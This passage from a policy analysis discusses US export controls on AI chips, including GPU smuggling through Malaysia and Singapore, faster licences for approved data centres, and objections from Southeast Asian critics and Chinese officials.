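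A tariff is a poorly targeted penalty for smuggling because it falls on companies that don't handle GPUs, such as exporters of furniture and rubber gloves. An Entity List addition affects particular companies, and Malaysia responded quickly to the November addition by saying it would tell data centres not to serve the seven listed firms. But neither penalty gives a ministry the import records or trained inspectors it lacks.

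The most useful reward in practice is a faster licence. BIS took an average of 62 days to process applications in 2025. If the 512 GPUs in the hypothetical shipment were for an honest operator and would rent for $3 an hour each, a wait that long would cost the operator up to $2.3 million in lost rent. An operator would accept a good deal of inspection to avoid that loss.

BIS has a precedent in the United Arab Emirates, where chips need a licence unless every company in the transaction is pre-approved, according to Holland & Knight. A July 2026 rule that gave the Emirates "enhanced favorable treatment" created this arrangement. But the November 2026 rule also abolished the Data Center Validated End User authorisation, A&O Shearman notes. That authorisation let BIS approve a foreign data centre in advance, so the centre could receive chips without a licence for each order.

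BIS should offer something similar to data centres in Malaysia and Singapore that register their serial numbers, disclose their owners and admit inspectors. Approving individual companies makes more sense than approving whole countries, since even a cooperative government can't vouch for every operator. Smugglers would want to use an approved company as cover, so each approval should be limited to a fixed number of GPUs and end if the company can't account for them. Washington could reserve tariffs for governments that knowingly protect smugglers. So far the public record shows governments that lacked information or legal powers rather than ones that knowingly protected smugglers.

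### Objections from Southeast Asia and China

Critics in the region argue that broad controls hurt lawful business. *The Nvidia Affair*, an opinion article in *Eurasia Review*, says that Southeast Asian countries are building data centres for their own economies, and that broad restrictions could raise costs, delay projects and deter investment. It adds that tougher rules "cannot repair weak coordination". The exception for American companies strengthens this complaint by giving them an advantage over local rivals.

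American officials can reply that they chose the five countries because diversion is more likely there, and that a licence requirement is not a ban. They can add that about half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, so part of the lawful business at risk is the business the United States wants to restrict. These points answer the argument for leaving the rules as they were, but they do little for an operator with only local customers. Shared records would help that operator, because BIS could approve its licence quickly if Malaysia could confirm who it was and what it ran.

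China objects to third countries enforcing American rules. In June 2025, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China opposed "any act of coercing other countries to restrict their cooperation with China". After the San Francisco Declaration, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and criticised "exclusive groupings" (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

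The objection is weakest against checks for false documents. Guo also said that China required its companies to obey local laws, which now include Malaysia's export permit and Singapore's ban on fraud. Malaysia can therefore inspect a server at a Malaysian airport without taking a position on American policy.

The objection has more force against the limits on renting. A Chinese company that openly rents GPUs in Johor may not be deceiving anyone or breaking Malaysian law. By telling its data centres to follow the November 2026 rule, Malaysia is asking them to turn away such customers because Washington wants them to. The United States replies that the chips are subject to US law and that anyone who buys them accepts its conditions. Malaysia can accept that as a condition of access to Nvidia's chips, but it will find it harder to tell Beijing that it is only enforcing its own law.
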